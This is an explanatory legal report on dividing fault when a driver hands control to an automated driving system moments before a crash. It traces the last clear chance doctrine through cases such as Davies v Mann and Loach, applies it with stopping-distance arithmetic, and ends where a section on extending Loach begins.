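# Dividing fault when a person hands control to an AI moments before harm

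## What does it mean to hand control to an AI?

Automated systems can now do some or all of the driving in a car, and a person usually decides when to switch them on. If someone gets hurt soon afterward, courts have to divide the fault between the person who switched the system on and the people and companies behind it. The same problem comes up wherever a person shares control with an AI, but most of the evidence so far comes from cars.

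Suppose a driver is doing 90 kilometres an hour on a motorway. She presses a button on the steering wheel, the car begins to steer itself and hold its speed, and she looks down at her phone. Four seconds later the car hits a broken-down van in her lane, injuring its driver. She wasn't steering or braking at the moment of impact, but she chose when to hand over control, and the system had been steering for only four seconds. How much that matters depends a good deal on the kind of system she switched on.

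### Supervised and unsupervised automation

The usual classification has six levels, set out in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) by SAE, a standards body for vehicle engineers. *Driving Automation Definitions* notes that the levels describe individual features, so one car can have features at different levels. The table follows the short version in *Levels of Automation*, a chart from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

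| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or momentary emergency help | Drives and watches |
| 1 | Steers, or controls speed | Drives and watches |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Drives and watches |
| 3 | Drives, under stated conditions | Stays ready to drive on request |
| 4 | Drives, within limited areas | Rides |
| 5 | Drives on all roads in all conditions | Rides |

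For questions of fault, the line between Level 2 and Level 3 matters most. Level 2 is supervised automation, in which the system steers and brakes while a person watches and stands ready to act. In a chart reproduced in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), SAE tells users of such features that they are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". From Level 3 up, automation is unsupervised, so the system drives without anyone watching as long as the car stays within its operating conditions, which are the roads, speeds and weather its maker designed it for.

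Those conditions can be narrow. When Mercedes announced a Level 3 system for American buyers in 2023, it was authorised only in Nevada and worked only on freeways, at up to forty miles an hour, in good light and decent weather (Robertson, *Litigating Partial Autonomy*, 2024). A UN forum adopted the first global regulations for unsupervised systems only in June 2026, requiring them to perform at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

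If the driver in the example had switched on a Level 3 system within its operating conditions, she might have been allowed to look at her phone. With a Level 2 system, she was supposed to be watching the road. The international rules for supervised systems don't treat using one as giving up control, even though the car does the steering. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which sets the conditions for approving such systems in the countries that apply it, states that there is "no transfer in the driver's responsibility" for control of the vehicle. The system controls steering and speed, while the driver has to do everything else, including judging whether the system is working adequately.

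The regulation also requires makers to monitor drivers' hands and eyes to check that they stay engaged. Above 10 km/h, the system must warn a driver to look at the road once she has looked away for five seconds, and must escalate the warning within another three. Makers may set the warnings to come sooner. But if the car crashes four seconds after she presses the button, the system could have met this requirement without warning her to look at the road.

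Robertson, a law professor, thinks it is a mistake to treat the driver's continuing responsibility as sole responsibility. She reports that carmakers generally believe a human in the driving seat bears all the liability, and argues that they are probably wrong about both current American law and what is fair. She describes driving with a Level 2 system as a collaboration in which the machine's good performance leads the human to rely on it too much and react too slowly. UNECE acknowledges in its regulation that the better the system, the less closely a driver is likely to supervise it. That regulation covers vehicle approval and doesn't settle who pays for a crash. It seems more defensible to say that a driver who switches on supervised automation keeps her duty to watch and act, while the maker also has duties.

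### Handover, takeover and override

In this report, a handover is when a person passes control to an automated system, and a takeover is when control passes from the system back to a person. Everyday usage of these words is looser.

Handing control to a driving system can take two stages. Under UNECE's rules, only a deliberate act by the driver can switch on a supervised system. The system stays in stand-by until certain conditions are met, then begins to steer and control speed. Among other things, the driver must have fastened her seat belt, and the system must be able to monitor her attention and have detected no relevant fault and no sign that it is outside its operating conditions. A driver who presses the button and looks away at once may therefore leave the car with nobody steering it, for a moment or longer. The required conditions do not include a lane clear of obstacles, though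 makers may add conditions of their own.

Takeovers often begin with a transition demand, a signal from the system that the person should take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of the research, describes two quantities researchers use to measure what happens next. The time budget is the time between the signal and the system disengaging. Takeover time is how long the person needs to take over. The review counts it up to the driver's first conscious input, not the first touch of the wheel, because someone can grab a wheel before understanding what is in front of the car. If takeover time exceeds the time budget, no one is really driving during the gap.

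An override is a human input that replaces part of what the system is doing while the system stays on. Under UNECE's rules, a driver who brakes harder than the system cancels its speed control until she takes a separate action to restore it. If she presses the accelerator harder than the system would, she also overrides its speed control, but the system resumes it by itself afterwards. She overrides the steering assistance by turning the wheel, and this must not take more than 50 newtons of force, about what it takes to hold up a five-kilogram weight.

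So one party can control the steering while the other controls the speed. If the driver in the example had kept pressing the accelerator, the car might have been steering itself towards the van while she prevented the braking that would have stopped it.

### Who answers for the machine

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of judges, barristers and academics, published a legal statement on AI harms. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), it starts from the premise that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot themselves be liable, so responsibility has to fall on the people and companies that develop, deploy and use them. The statement does not bind courts, and it covers only the private law of England and Wales.

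Lawmakers could change this, but there is little sign that they will. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, raised the idea of legal personality for AI in its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025). The Commission called the idea a "potentially radical option" and proposed no specific reform, according to Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025). James (2026) reported in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that a Kentucky state representative has proposed a bill to confirm that AI is not a person and cannot shield anyone from criminal liability.

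"The machine's share" of fault is therefore shorthand for the share of some person or company. Usually that will be the maker, meaning the company that designs or sells the system. It could also be a deployer, such as a firm running a fleet of driverless taxis, or an owner who ignored a fault before lending out the car. In the taskforce's view, the more a system does by itself, the stronger the case against the companies behind it. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes its view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for what an AI does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. But the taskforce added that much will depend on how closely someone supervised the system, or should have.

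### The legal vocabulary

Most claims after a crash rest on negligence, which is carelessness that harms someone whom the careless person had a duty to protect. A claimant has to show several things, including duty and breach. Drivers owe a duty of care to other people on the road, and so, broadly, do companies that sell cars. A breach is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken, and looking at a phone while supervising a Level 2 system is a likely example.

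The claimant must also show that the breach was a factual cause of the harm, which lawyers test by asking whether the harm would have happened "but for" the breach. Suppose the driver would have stopped in time had she been watching, and the car would have stopped in time had its software recognised the van. Her inattention and the software's failure are then both factual causes of the crash, so the test does not help divide fault between them.

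Proximate cause, which English lawyers call legal causation, limits how far responsibility extends along a chain of events, and a later event can break that chain. Freshfields relays the taskforce's example of a knife manufacturer, who generally isn't liable when a criminal stabs someone, because the criminal's independent decision comes in between. After a handover, the driver can make a version of this argument by pointing to what the system did after she let go, and the maker can do so by pointing to her failure to step in.

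A claimant can also allege a product defect, which shifts attention from the seller's conduct to the product itself. Robertson describes the three standard kinds. A car with a badly fitted camera has a manufacturing defect. If every car of that model fails to recognise stationary vans, the defect is in the design, and if the maker knew of the weakness and didn't tell buyers, the defect is in the warnings. Under strict liability, some product claims succeed without proof that anyone was careless. In England, strict liability typically covers AI only when it is part of a physical product, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). That includes AI in a car but not most standalone software.

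More than one party can be at fault, including the injured person. If the driver had hurt herself and sued the maker, her own carelessness would count against her. Most courts would now reduce her damages in proportion to her fault. An older rule would have left her with nothing unless the maker had the last clear chance to prevent the crash.

### Three timelines

The four seconds in the example leave out something that matters a great deal, which is when the van became a danger.

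The hazard may have been in plain view before the driver pressed the button to hand control to the system. If so, her decision to hand over is open to criticism, whatever the system did next.

Or the van may have been moving normally and stopped suddenly two seconds after she pressed the button. In that case the danger arose after the handover, and she may have done nothing wrong by switching the system on. Fault then depends on how she and the system each behaved once the van began to stop.

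The remaining possibility is that neither the driver nor the system could have prevented the collision after the handover. This happens when the car is already too close to stop in time. At 90 km/h a car covers 25 metres a second. Its stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is its speed and a is its deceleration, so if hard braking takes 8 metres per second off the speed every second, the car needs 25²/16, or about 39 metres. In the original example, the driver pressed the button 100 metres from a stationary van, four seconds before impact. A system that braked instantly could have stopped in time by braking as late as 1.6 seconds before impact. A driver who takes a second and a half to notice the van and reach the pedal has to start reacting about 77 metres away, some three seconds before impact. She therefore had roughly one second after the handover in which looking up could still have prevented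 the collision, and the system had more than two seconds in which to brake.

Now suppose she pressed the button with the van only 25 metres ahead. Braking could not have stopped the car in time, so the collision was unavoidable by then unless there was room to swerve. But instant hard braking would have cut the impact speed from 90 km/h to 54, so a system that did nothing might still have made the injuries worse. There is also the question of what the driver had been doing before she reached for the button, while she still had room to stop.

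## What was the last clear chance rule, and why did courts adopt it?

Last clear chance was an exception to contributory negligence, the older rule that would have left the careless driver with nothing. Common law courts could not split a loss, so a claimant recovered either all of her damages or none.

The Alberta Law Reform Institute's *Last Clear Chance Rule* (1997), which argues for abolishing the rule in that Canadian province, describes how it developed. At first, a defendant who was at fault paid for the whole loss. That seemed unjust when the claimant was partly responsible, so courts barred careless claimants from recovering damages. The bar seemed unjust when the defendant had been careless too, so courts made the last clear chance rule an exception to it.

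### The pole and the donkey

Lawyers usually trace the bar to *Butterfield v. Forrester* (1809), a case in the English Court of King's Bench. A man repairing his house in Derby had put a pole across part of the road, leaving another street free. The claimant left a pub at about eight on an August evening, rode off "violently", hit the pole and fell with his horse. A witness said there was still enough light to see the pole from a hundred yards away. A rider galloping at 40 km/h would have covered that distance in about eight seconds.

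The trial judge, Bayley, told the jury to find for the defendant if a rider taking ordinary care could have avoided the pole and the claimant had been riding extremely hard and without ordinary care. The jury found for the defendant. The claimant's lawyer asked for a new trial, citing a textbook rule that a man may sue over logs laid across a highway even if a careful rider could have passed them safely. The court refused. Lord Ellenborough, the Chief Justice, held that the claimant could win only if the obstruction was the defendant's fault and he himself had taken ordinary care. One person's fault, he said, "will not dispense with another's using ordinary care for himself".

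That reasoning applies to any careless claimant, whether the carelessness came first or last. But the rider in *Butterfield* was also the last person who could have prevented the accident, since the pole was already in place. Philbrick says in *Loss Apportionment in Negligence Cases* that Bayley's direction can therefore be read as a last-opportunity rule. Ellenborough had directed the jury differently six years earlier in *Clay v. Wood*. He said the defendant was bound to steer clear of the claimant, even though the claimant was on the wrong side of the road. Philbrick thinks judges and juries in these early cases were trying to put the loss on whoever was more to blame, and that their talk of causes mostly confused matters.

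The exception is usually traced to another English court, the Exchequer, in *Davies v. Mann* (1842). A man had tied his donkey's front feet together and left it to graze on a public road. A horse-drawn wagon came down a slope at what a witness called "a smartish pace", with its driver some way behind the horses, and ran over the donkey. The trial judge told the jury to find for the donkey's owner if the driver could have avoided the accident with ordinary care, and the jury awarded the owner forty shillings.

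The defendant's lawyer argued from *Butterfield* that when both sides are at fault, neither can sue. The court disagreed, holding that a claimant's negligence barred his claim only if he could have avoided the consequences of the defendant's negligence with ordinary care. Otherwise, the court said, a man might justify driving over goods left on a highway, or over someone asleep there. In this case, the driver could have slowed down for the donkey, which couldn't get out of the way.

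So the court did not have to overrule *Butterfield*. In both cases, the person who had the last chance to prevent the accident lost. The Alberta Law Reform Institute notes that, at least in theory, the rule also came to bar recovery by claimants who had the last clear chance, although their contributory negligence already barred it.

### What the defendant had to know

Later courts had to decide what counted as a chance, including whether a driver had one if he never saw the person in front of him. The best-known American answer is in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), a summary of the common law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. Courts often follow the *Restatement* but don't have to.

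Section 479 covers a helpless claimant, someone who carelessly got into danger and can no longer get out of it, such as a man who has caught his foot in a railway track. He can recover if the train driver still had an opportunity to avoid hitting him and carelessly failed to use it. This applies even if the driver didn't see him, as long as the driver would have discovered him and had reason to realise the danger by keeping the lookout he owed the man at that point.

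Section 480 covers an inattentive claimant, who could still escape by paying attention. Suppose a man is reading a newspaper as he walks along a railway track. He can recover only if the driver actually knew he was there, so he recovers nothing if the driver was also distracted and never saw him. The driver must also have realised, or had reason to realise, that the man wasn't paying attention and so was unlikely to save himself. If the driver then carelessly fails to brake or sound the whistle, the man recovers in full.

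The difference makes some sense. When neither person is looking, either could prevent the collision by looking up, so neither has a later chance. A driver who has noticed that a man on the track isn't paying attention is in a better position to prevent a collision. At first the driver might reasonably expect the man to step off, but not once the man has ignored the whistle.

Courts have differed on who must prove all this. In *Alford v. Magee* (1952), the High Court of Australia held that a claimant did not have to prove that the defendant had missed a last opportunity to avoid the harm. American courts have generally required the claimant to prove it.

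Both sections of the Restatement also require the defendant to have had an opportunity at the time to avoid the harm. This requirement raises a problem when the defendant had already lost that opportunity through his own earlier conduct.

### The railway with the defective brake

Benjamin Sands was riding in a cart in British Columbia when it went onto a level crossing in front of an electric railway car. The car's driver applied the brake, but the car hit the cart and killed Sands. The jury found Sands negligent for not looking out for traffic. According to Casemine's *Ultimate Negligence Overriding Contributory Negligence*, a summary of the case, the railway company was also negligent because the car was going too fast and its brake was defective. With a sound brake, the driver could have stopped in time.

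Sands's estate sued, and the case reached the Privy Council, which then heard final appeals from Canada. The company had sent out the car with a bad brake before Sands came near the crossing, and once he was in danger, the driver did what he could. On a strict view, the company had no chance to save Sands after his own mistake, so the exception did not apply and his estate should have recovered nothing.

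Lord Sumner rejected that argument in the Privy Council's *British Columbia Electric Railway Company, Limited v. Loach* (1915, usually dated 1916). If the brake had been good and the driver careless, the company would have had to pay, because its driver would have wasted the last chance to avoid the accident. It made no sense to put the company in a better position for supplying a careful driver and a bad brake. So the court treated the company as if it still had the chance that its own negligence had destroyed, and the estate recovered in full.

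Suppose the car needed 60 metres to stop with a good brake and 100 with the bad one, and the cart appeared 80 metres ahead. A driver with a good brake who daydreamed for the first 30 metres would have hit the cart, and the company would have been liable. A driver with the bad brake who reacted at once would also have hit it. Without *Loach*, the company would have paid nothing in the second case, even though it was just as responsible for the car's failure to stop in time.

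The heading of the law report describes the company's fault as "Continuing Negligence". On that view, the failure to provide a working brake lasted until the collision, while Sands's carelessness ended once he could do nothing more to save himself. Casemine's summary describes his negligence as the original and the company's as what followed, which hides the difficulty that the company's fault came first. In a later case, the Chief Justice of Canada more accurately called the company's fault in *Loach* "disabling negligence", meaning that it came before Sands's negligence but its effects lasted beyond it.

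That later case was the Supreme Court of Canada's *Stanley v. The National Fruit Company Limited* (1930). Isaac Stanley was crossing a junction in Saskatoon diagonally and stopped in the road to let some vehicles pass. Two cars passed him, but a truck six or eight feet behind the second car took the turn wider and hit him. The truck's driver said he was going about 10 miles an hour and first saw Stanley about six feet away, too late to stop.

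So this driver could no longer avoid the accident by the time he saw Stanley. The court still held his employer liable, three to two. Justice Lamont compared him to a driver who had let someone bandage his eyes before the turn, because he had stayed so close to the car in front that he couldn't see part of the road he was driving over. Lamont held that even if Stanley was careless not to look out for the truck, the driver's negligence was later and separate. The dissenters wanted a new trial, partly because the trial judge hadn't considered whether there had been disabling negligence of the kind in *Loach*.

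These cases show a weakness in any rule that depends on who was careless last, because the answer can change with how the fault is described. The truck driver's last careless act might have been pulling up close behind the car or continuing around the corner blind. The railway's last careless act might have been sending out the car with a bad brake or running it without a good one.

Most American courts did not follow *Loach*. Under section 479, a defendant must have failed to use an opportunity that existed at the time, and the railway's driver had used his. Philbrick argues that the first Restatement's version of this approach, from 1934, misrepresents what a defendant did wrong by excluding his earlier negligence. *Loach* seems right to me in one important respect, which is that a company shouldn't be able to escape a duty to stop by making itself unable to stop.

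### Softening a harsh rule

The last clear chance rule let the order of events decide who bore the whole loss. The simplest historical explanation is that judges disliked the contributory negligence bar and wanted a way around it. The Alberta Law Reform Institute gives this account, and it fits *Davies v. Mann*, where the bar would have let a man who drove over a helpless animal pay nothing. Philbrick adds that juries have always roughly compared the parties' faults in their verdicts, sometimes in defiance of the judge.

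This is only a limited justification, because the exception moved the entire loss from one careless person to another. The donkey's owner recovered his forty shillings in full, although he had tied the animal's feet and left it on a road. Philbrick thinks this was defensible to the extent that it put the loss on the party who was more at fault. But the last person to be careless isn't always the most careless. A driver who glances at a shop window for two seconds may have the last chance to avoid a man who lay down drunk in the road an hour earlier.

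### Treating the last act as the cause

Judges more often said that the last careless act was the real cause of the harm. In *Davies v. Mann*, the trial judge told the jury that the owner could win if the driver's conduct was the "proximate cause" of the injury. Lamont said that Stanley's carelessness contributed to his accident only in the sense that the accident wouldn't have happened without it.

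However, the same is true of the later act, since the donkey would have lived if either its owner or the driver had taken care. Philbrick quotes Lord Campbell's unusually frank comment on the case. Campbell accepted that the accident could not have happened without the owner's negligence, but said the law did not treat that negligence as a contributing cause.

The contributory negligence bar makes the causal explanation harder to accept. Philbrick points out that under the first Restatement, a claimant's negligence could count as contributing to the harm whether it came before or after the defendant's. Order mattered only for last clear chance. If an earlier act stops being a cause when a later one intervenes, it seems order should matter for the bar too.

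Causation also cannot explain what the defendant had to know to be liable. A train driver who fails to look causes the collision just as much whether the man on the track is stuck or reading. Yet under the Restatement, the driver is liable to the man who is stuck but not to the man who is reading. That distinction is easier to understand as a judgment about blame.

Lord Birkenhead made a more modest version of the argument in a passage on ship and road collisions that Lamont quoted in *Stanley*. He said that courts should look only to the later negligence where they can draw a clear line between the two acts. But sometimes the second act is so mixed up with the situation created by the first that both are part of the cause. And if the first party leaves the second with no real time to think, the second may not be negligent, even if he does the wrong thing. So the gap between the two acts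 matters as well as their order.

### Giving the last person a reason to act

Economists have defended the rule differently, by looking at how it affects what people do before an accident. In *Automatorts*, Talley (2019) uses the standard framework, in which the chance of an accident depends on the precautions everyone involved takes. A good liability rule leads each party to take the precautions that are worth their cost.

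Donald Wittman's *Optimal Pricing of Sequential Inputs* (1981) and Steven Shavell's *Torts in Which Victim and Injurer Act Sequentially* (1983) applied this kind of analysis to accidents where one party acts before the other. The second party can often see what the first has done, so a rule has to encourage the first to be careful and also encourage the second to step in if the first was careless.

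Suppose a harm of $100 will happen unless someone prevents it. The first party can prevent it for $10, and the last party for $20. It is cheaper for the first party to act, but if he doesn't, the last party should still spend $20 to prevent the $100 harm.

Suppose the first party is the donkey's owner, who could keep it in a field for 10, and the last is the wagon driver, who could slow down at a cost of 20. Under the bar, a careless owner bears the loss himself, so he has good reason to spend the 10. But if he is careless anyway, the driver has no legal reason to slow down, because he won't have to pay for the donkey. That leads to a loss of 100 that spending 20 would have prevented. Last clear chance solves this problem by making the driver liable, so he would rather spend 20 than pay 100.

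Now suppose that only the last party ever pays. An owner who knows this can save 10 by leaving his donkey on the road and relying on the driver to slow down, which costs the driver 20. There is no accident and no lawsuit, but the precaution costs twice as much as necessary. If drivers carelessly fail to slow down one time in four, the average cost rises to 40 (three-quarters of 20 plus a quarter of 100). The owner still has no reason to spend the 10, because he recovers the full value of his donkey whenever a driver kills it.

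One solution is to make the last party liable for the harm while making the first party pay for the trouble he caused. If a careless owner owed the driver 20 for slowing down, he would rather spend 10 on a field for the donkey. The driver would still have reason to slow down for any donkey that got out. Wittman's analysis points toward this solution. He connects last clear chance with the rules on mitigation, under which an injured party must take reasonable steps to limit a loss but can usually recover the cost of those steps.

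| Rule | Total cost if the owner responds to the rule | Total cost if the owner slips up anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Careless owner bears the loss | 10 | 100 |
| Only the driver pays | 20 | 20 |
| Driver pays for harm, owner pays for the driver's precautions | 10 | 20 |

The table assumes that the driver also responds to the rule. Hardly anyone would sue a stranger for having made him brake, so the last rule would be difficult to apply on the road. Splitting the loss is more practical but doesn't fully solve the problem. If the owner had to bear half of any loss, he would have reason to spend 10 only if more than one driver in five failed to slow down, because at lower rates his half of the expected loss would be less than 10.

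Few people would step in front of a wagon because a court would later award them damages. The incentive is more plausible for a business making routine decisions about maintenance or design, which strengthens the case for *Loach*. If a railway pays only when it has a chance left to stop, it can save on both repairs and damages by neglecting its brakes.

The same flaw appears when the defendant acts first. The man in Derby paid no damages for his pole because the rider could have avoided it. If putting a lamp beside the pole would have been less of a burden than riding slowly through the town, a rule that puts the whole loss on whoever had the last chance to avoid it gives the man no reason to put one there. The economic argument therefore supports holding the last person responsible for failing to avoid the harm, but it doesn't support excusing everyone else.

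### Why most places dropped it

Once courts could divide a loss, they no longer needed an exception to the rule that barred careless claimants from recovering. Talley reports that most American states used that bar until the mid-twentieth century and that only a handful still do. Many of the others absorbed last clear chance into the division of fault by percentage, as California's Supreme Court did in *Li v. Yellow Cab* (1975).

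The last clear chance rule sometimes survived the bar on recovery to which it was an exception. Alberta had a statute for dividing losses, but it also prohibited judges from considering whether one party could have avoided the consequences of the other's fault unless the later act was "clearly subsequent to and severable from" the earlier one. This implied that a party whose last chance was separate enough might still bear the whole loss. In the 1990s, in *Wickberg v. Patterson*, Alberta's Court of Appeal called the rule "the dandelion of causation analysis" and the surviving provisions a trap. It held that the provisions applied only where the earlier fault was already too remote from the injury for liability, so they added nothing to existing law.

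The Alberta Law Reform Institute recommended abolishing the rule in 1979 and again after that judgment. It argued that an all-or-nothing rule was inconsistent with dividing losses by fault. It also considered the rule unnecessary as a test of causation, because courts could already ask whether a careless act was a proximate cause of the harm, and could find more than one such cause. The Institute admitted that it isn't easy to predict how a court will apply the proximate cause test, but thought that test more flexible and less arbitrary than asking who had the last chance.

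### Where it survives

Last clear chance is still important where contributory negligence bars recovery. Talley names Alabama, Maryland and Virginia among the states that have kept this bar. North Carolina and the District of Columbia have also kept it, though the District makes exceptions.

The rule varies by state. In *Greear v. Noland Co.* (1955), Virginia's highest court made much the same distinction as the Restatement. A defendant who should have seen a helpless claimant can be liable, but an inattentive claimant must show that the defendant actually saw her. Alabama's courts usually call the rule "subsequent negligence" and require proof that the defendant knew of the claimant's danger. In North Carolina, the claimant must show that the defendant had the time and the means to avoid the injury.

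Maryland's courts apply the rule only if the defendant had a fresh opportunity to avoid the harm after both parties had been careless, and failed to use it. The railway in *Loach* would have a strong defence there, because its driver never had a working brake. In *Coleman v. Soccer Association of Columbia* (2013), Maryland's highest court declined to abandon the contributory negligence bar and left any change to the legislature.

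In 2016, the District of Columbia changed its law so that when a motor vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist, the injured person's negligence no longer bars the claim unless it was a proximate cause of the injury and greater than the combined negligence of all the defendants. The District later extended this protection to other vulnerable road users. The statute kept the last clear chance rule, so a pedestrian who was mostly at fault can still try to rely on it. A careless driver who sues another driver or a carmaker is still barred from recovering unless last clear chance applies.

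## Who has the last clear chance after a handover to an AI?

Courts developed the last clear chance rule for people, and none of the judgments below applied it to a driving system. Any argument here that applies the rule to a machine instead of a human defendant extends the case law, and a court could reject it.

### A stopping-distance example

In a hypothetical case, a car is travelling at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) towards a truck that has stopped in its lane, with no room to swerve. Hard braking slows the car by 7 metres a second every second. The driver needs 1.5 seconds to respond to what she sees, and the automated system needs half a second. These delays are assumptions, and a driver looking up from a phone may well need longer.

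The car keeps its speed v during the delay r, then needs a further v²/2a to stop, where a is the deceleration. Dividing the total distance by v gives the latest moment at which someone can begin to respond and still stop in time:

t = r + v/2a

The variable t is the number of seconds before the collision that would happen if nobody braked. The driver's last chance to avoid the collision by braking comes at t = 1.5 + 30/14, or about 3.6 seconds, and the machine's comes at about 2.6 seconds.

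The table shows what either could achieve by starting to respond at the moment of the handover, if the other did nothing.

| Handover | Distance to truck | Driver alone | Machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds before impact | 150 m | Stops | Stops |
| 3 seconds before impact | 90 m | Hits at 16 m/s | Stops |
| 2 seconds before impact | 60 m | Hits at 26 m/s | Hits at 16 m/s |

After the five-second handover, the driver has about 1.4 seconds to start responding. The machine then has one more second in which it can still stop the car.

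With the three-second handover, the driver loses her chance to prevent the collision about 0.6 seconds before she presses the button. Once she presses it, only the machine can prevent the collision, and it has to start within about 0.4 seconds.

With the two-second handover, neither the driver nor the AI can stop the car in time. The driver had the last chance to do so, before the handover. But the AI can still cut the impact speed to about 16 m/s. This would remove about 70 per cent of the collision's energy, which rises with the square of the speed.

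That last case raises the question of whether making an injury less severe counts as avoiding harm. Section 479 of the *Restatement* refers to an opportunity to avoid "the harm", which need not mean the whole collision. If the driver died in a crash at 30 m/s but would have broken an arm at 16 m/s, the machine arguably had the last chance to prevent her death. In none of the judgments discussed here did the court divide an injury like this, and a court would need medical evidence about the injuries the slower crash would have caused.

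### Was the driver helpless or inattentive?

Suppose the driver survives and sues the maker. Under the *Restatement*, a helpless claimant can recover if the defendant should have noticed the danger, while an inattentive one must show that the defendant actually knew about her. Based on the arithmetic, the driver appears to have been inattentive until 3.6 seconds before impact and helpless after that. Judges have disagreed about whether an inattentive claimant can later count as helpless.

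In *Kenison v. Schaeffer* (Arizona Court of Appeals, 1980), Floyd Kenison drove into an intersection on a green light at about 40 mph. A deputy sheriff came through the red light with his siren and lights on. Neither saw the other in time. An accident expert testified that Kenison's last chance to avoid the collision came 1.9 seconds before impact, and that the deputy could still have avoided it three-quarters of a second later. The main opinion treated Kenison as helpless after his last chance had passed, though he lost for another reason.

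Judge Borowiec agreed with the result but thought Kenison had been inattentive all along. In his view, Kenison couldn't rely on being unable to avoid the harm at the end, because his own inattention had put him in that position. Otherwise, Borowiec said, almost every inattentive claimant would become helpless in the final moments, and there would be no need for separate rules for the two. He warned against letting an expert's calculations turn an inattentive claimant into a helpless one.

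*Zeni v. Anderson* (1976) suggests a different approach. In that case, the Michigan Supreme Court said that courts should classify the claimant as of the time when the defendant is first "charged with knowledge" of the danger. Eleanor Zeni, a nurse, was walking to work along a snowy road with her back to traffic when a student's car hit her. The court adopted both sections of the *Restatement* for future cases and let her $30,000 award stand.

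The Michigan approach has an odd result in the example. Suppose the system first had reason to detect the truck when it took control. If the driver handed over five seconds before the crash, she could still have saved herself at that point, so she counts as inattentive. If she handed over three seconds before the crash, she couldn't have, so she counts as helpless and has the easier claim. She would therefore be better off if she had waited longer to hand over. Borowiec's approach avoids this because the driver's inattention began while she was driving, and it seems better for handovers.

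### Can a driving system know about a danger?

If the driver counts as inattentive, her claim depends on what the defendant knew. *Mind the Gaps* (2025), a paper on autonomous vehicles, points out that negligence in law means carelessness, neglect or inattention, which only human minds can have. It adds that people reasonably expect a machine that replaces a person to do the job as safely. That expectation supports asking what the sensors should have detected, which doesn't require deciding what a machine believes.

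This may be enough for a helpless claimant, because section 479 doesn't require actual knowledge, as the Tennessee Court of Appeals (1981) confirmed. By extension, a maker would be responsible for what a reasonably designed system would have detected.

Some courts require that the defendant actually knew of the other person's danger. *The Last Hurrah for Last Clear Chance?* (2018), an article in a Georgia defence lawyers' journal, describes a case in which a car hit an apparently drunk man leaving a liquor store in the dark. The Georgia Court of Appeals ordered a new trial because there was no evidence that the driver "saw and knew of" the man's danger. Under this rule, the maker of a system that failed to detect the truck would seem to have a defence, even if a better system would have detected it.

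Data logs might show something close to actual knowledge, but they can be hard to interpret. In March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the system treated her as a new object each time the classification changed, so it could not use her earlier movements to tell that a collision was likely.

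Section 479 distinguishes between knowing of someone's situation and realising the danger, and a defendant who only had reason to realise the danger still meets the second requirement. The system's detection of Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact looks like knowledge of her situation, and its calculation at 1.2 seconds looks like realising the danger. A court that accepted this comparison could hold that the system had reason to realise the danger well before that calculation.

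An inattentive claimant also has to show that the defendant realised she wasn't paying attention. A train driver has to guess this from how someone is walking, but a supervised system that tracks its driver's eyes, as the UNECE regulation requires, may have a record of it. The system could therefore have data on both the truck and the driver's inattention, which is about as close as a machine could come to meeting the *Restatement*'s requirements.

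The defendant is the maker, which wasn't in the car. An employer is often held responsible for what its driver saw, and a court would have to decide whether a maker is likewise responsible for what its system detected. If the court decided that it is, but required the system to have actually detected the danger, makers with worse sensors would have a stronger defence. That is a good reason to prefer a standard based on what the system should have detected.

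### When is a chance clear?

Kenison lost because the deputy's chance wasn't "clear". The Arizona Court of Appeals held that the rule requires enough time "to think, appreciate and act" and shouldn't apply to accidents that happen fast. Three-quarters of a second was too short. The court also cited an Idaho case in which the danger became apparent six or seven tenths of a second before the accident.

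By that standard, the 0.4 seconds the machine has after a three-second handover is not a clear chance, and even the extra second after a five-second handover is doubtful. However, the court based its reasoning on the time a person needs to think. The 0.4 seconds is what remains after the machine's delay, so a system that worked as assumed could have used it. The Arizona opinion doesn't say whether the expert's three-quarters of a second also allowed for reaction time.

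It would make sense to judge whether a chance was clear by what the party in control could realistically do. Then 0.4 seconds might be a clear chance for a machine but not for a person. A judge could instead hold that the rule doesn't cover fast accidents, whoever or whatever is driving, but that would exclude most of the collisions in which the machine's speed matters.

A faster system would also have the last chance in more collisions, which is awkward for its maker. If a maker cut its system's delay from 0.5 to 0.2 seconds, the machine's last chance would come 2.3 seconds before impact instead of 2.6. But the faster system should also prevent more collisions, and under the rule the maker pays only when a careless failure wastes the chance.

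The case is harder if the software can't recognise a stopped truck at all. Section 479 requires a "then existing opportunity". Read literally, that excludes this software, which could not have recognised the truck however early the driver switched it on.

Wyatt (2019), in *Manufacturers Won't Bear All Liability For Driverless Vehicles*, discusses *Hudson v. Tesla*, a lawsuit that raises a similar issue. The driver alleged that his car's automated driving system was defective because it failed to identify a car left on a highway, a hazard his complaint called foreseeable. Wyatt, a defence lawyer, replies that foreseeability can depend on what the technology realistically can do or should be able to do. He says, for example, that even the fastest computer might miss a pedestrian who steps into the road a split second before the car arrives.

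That example supports only a narrow limit, because no design could give a machine time to stop for that pedestrian. A truck standing in a motorway lane, however, is a familiar hazard, and a system approved for motorways has several seconds to detect it if the view is clear. If a careful maker would have given the system the ability to detect it, the lack of that ability is part of the complaint against the maker and a weak defence.

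### Extending *Loach* to makers and drivers

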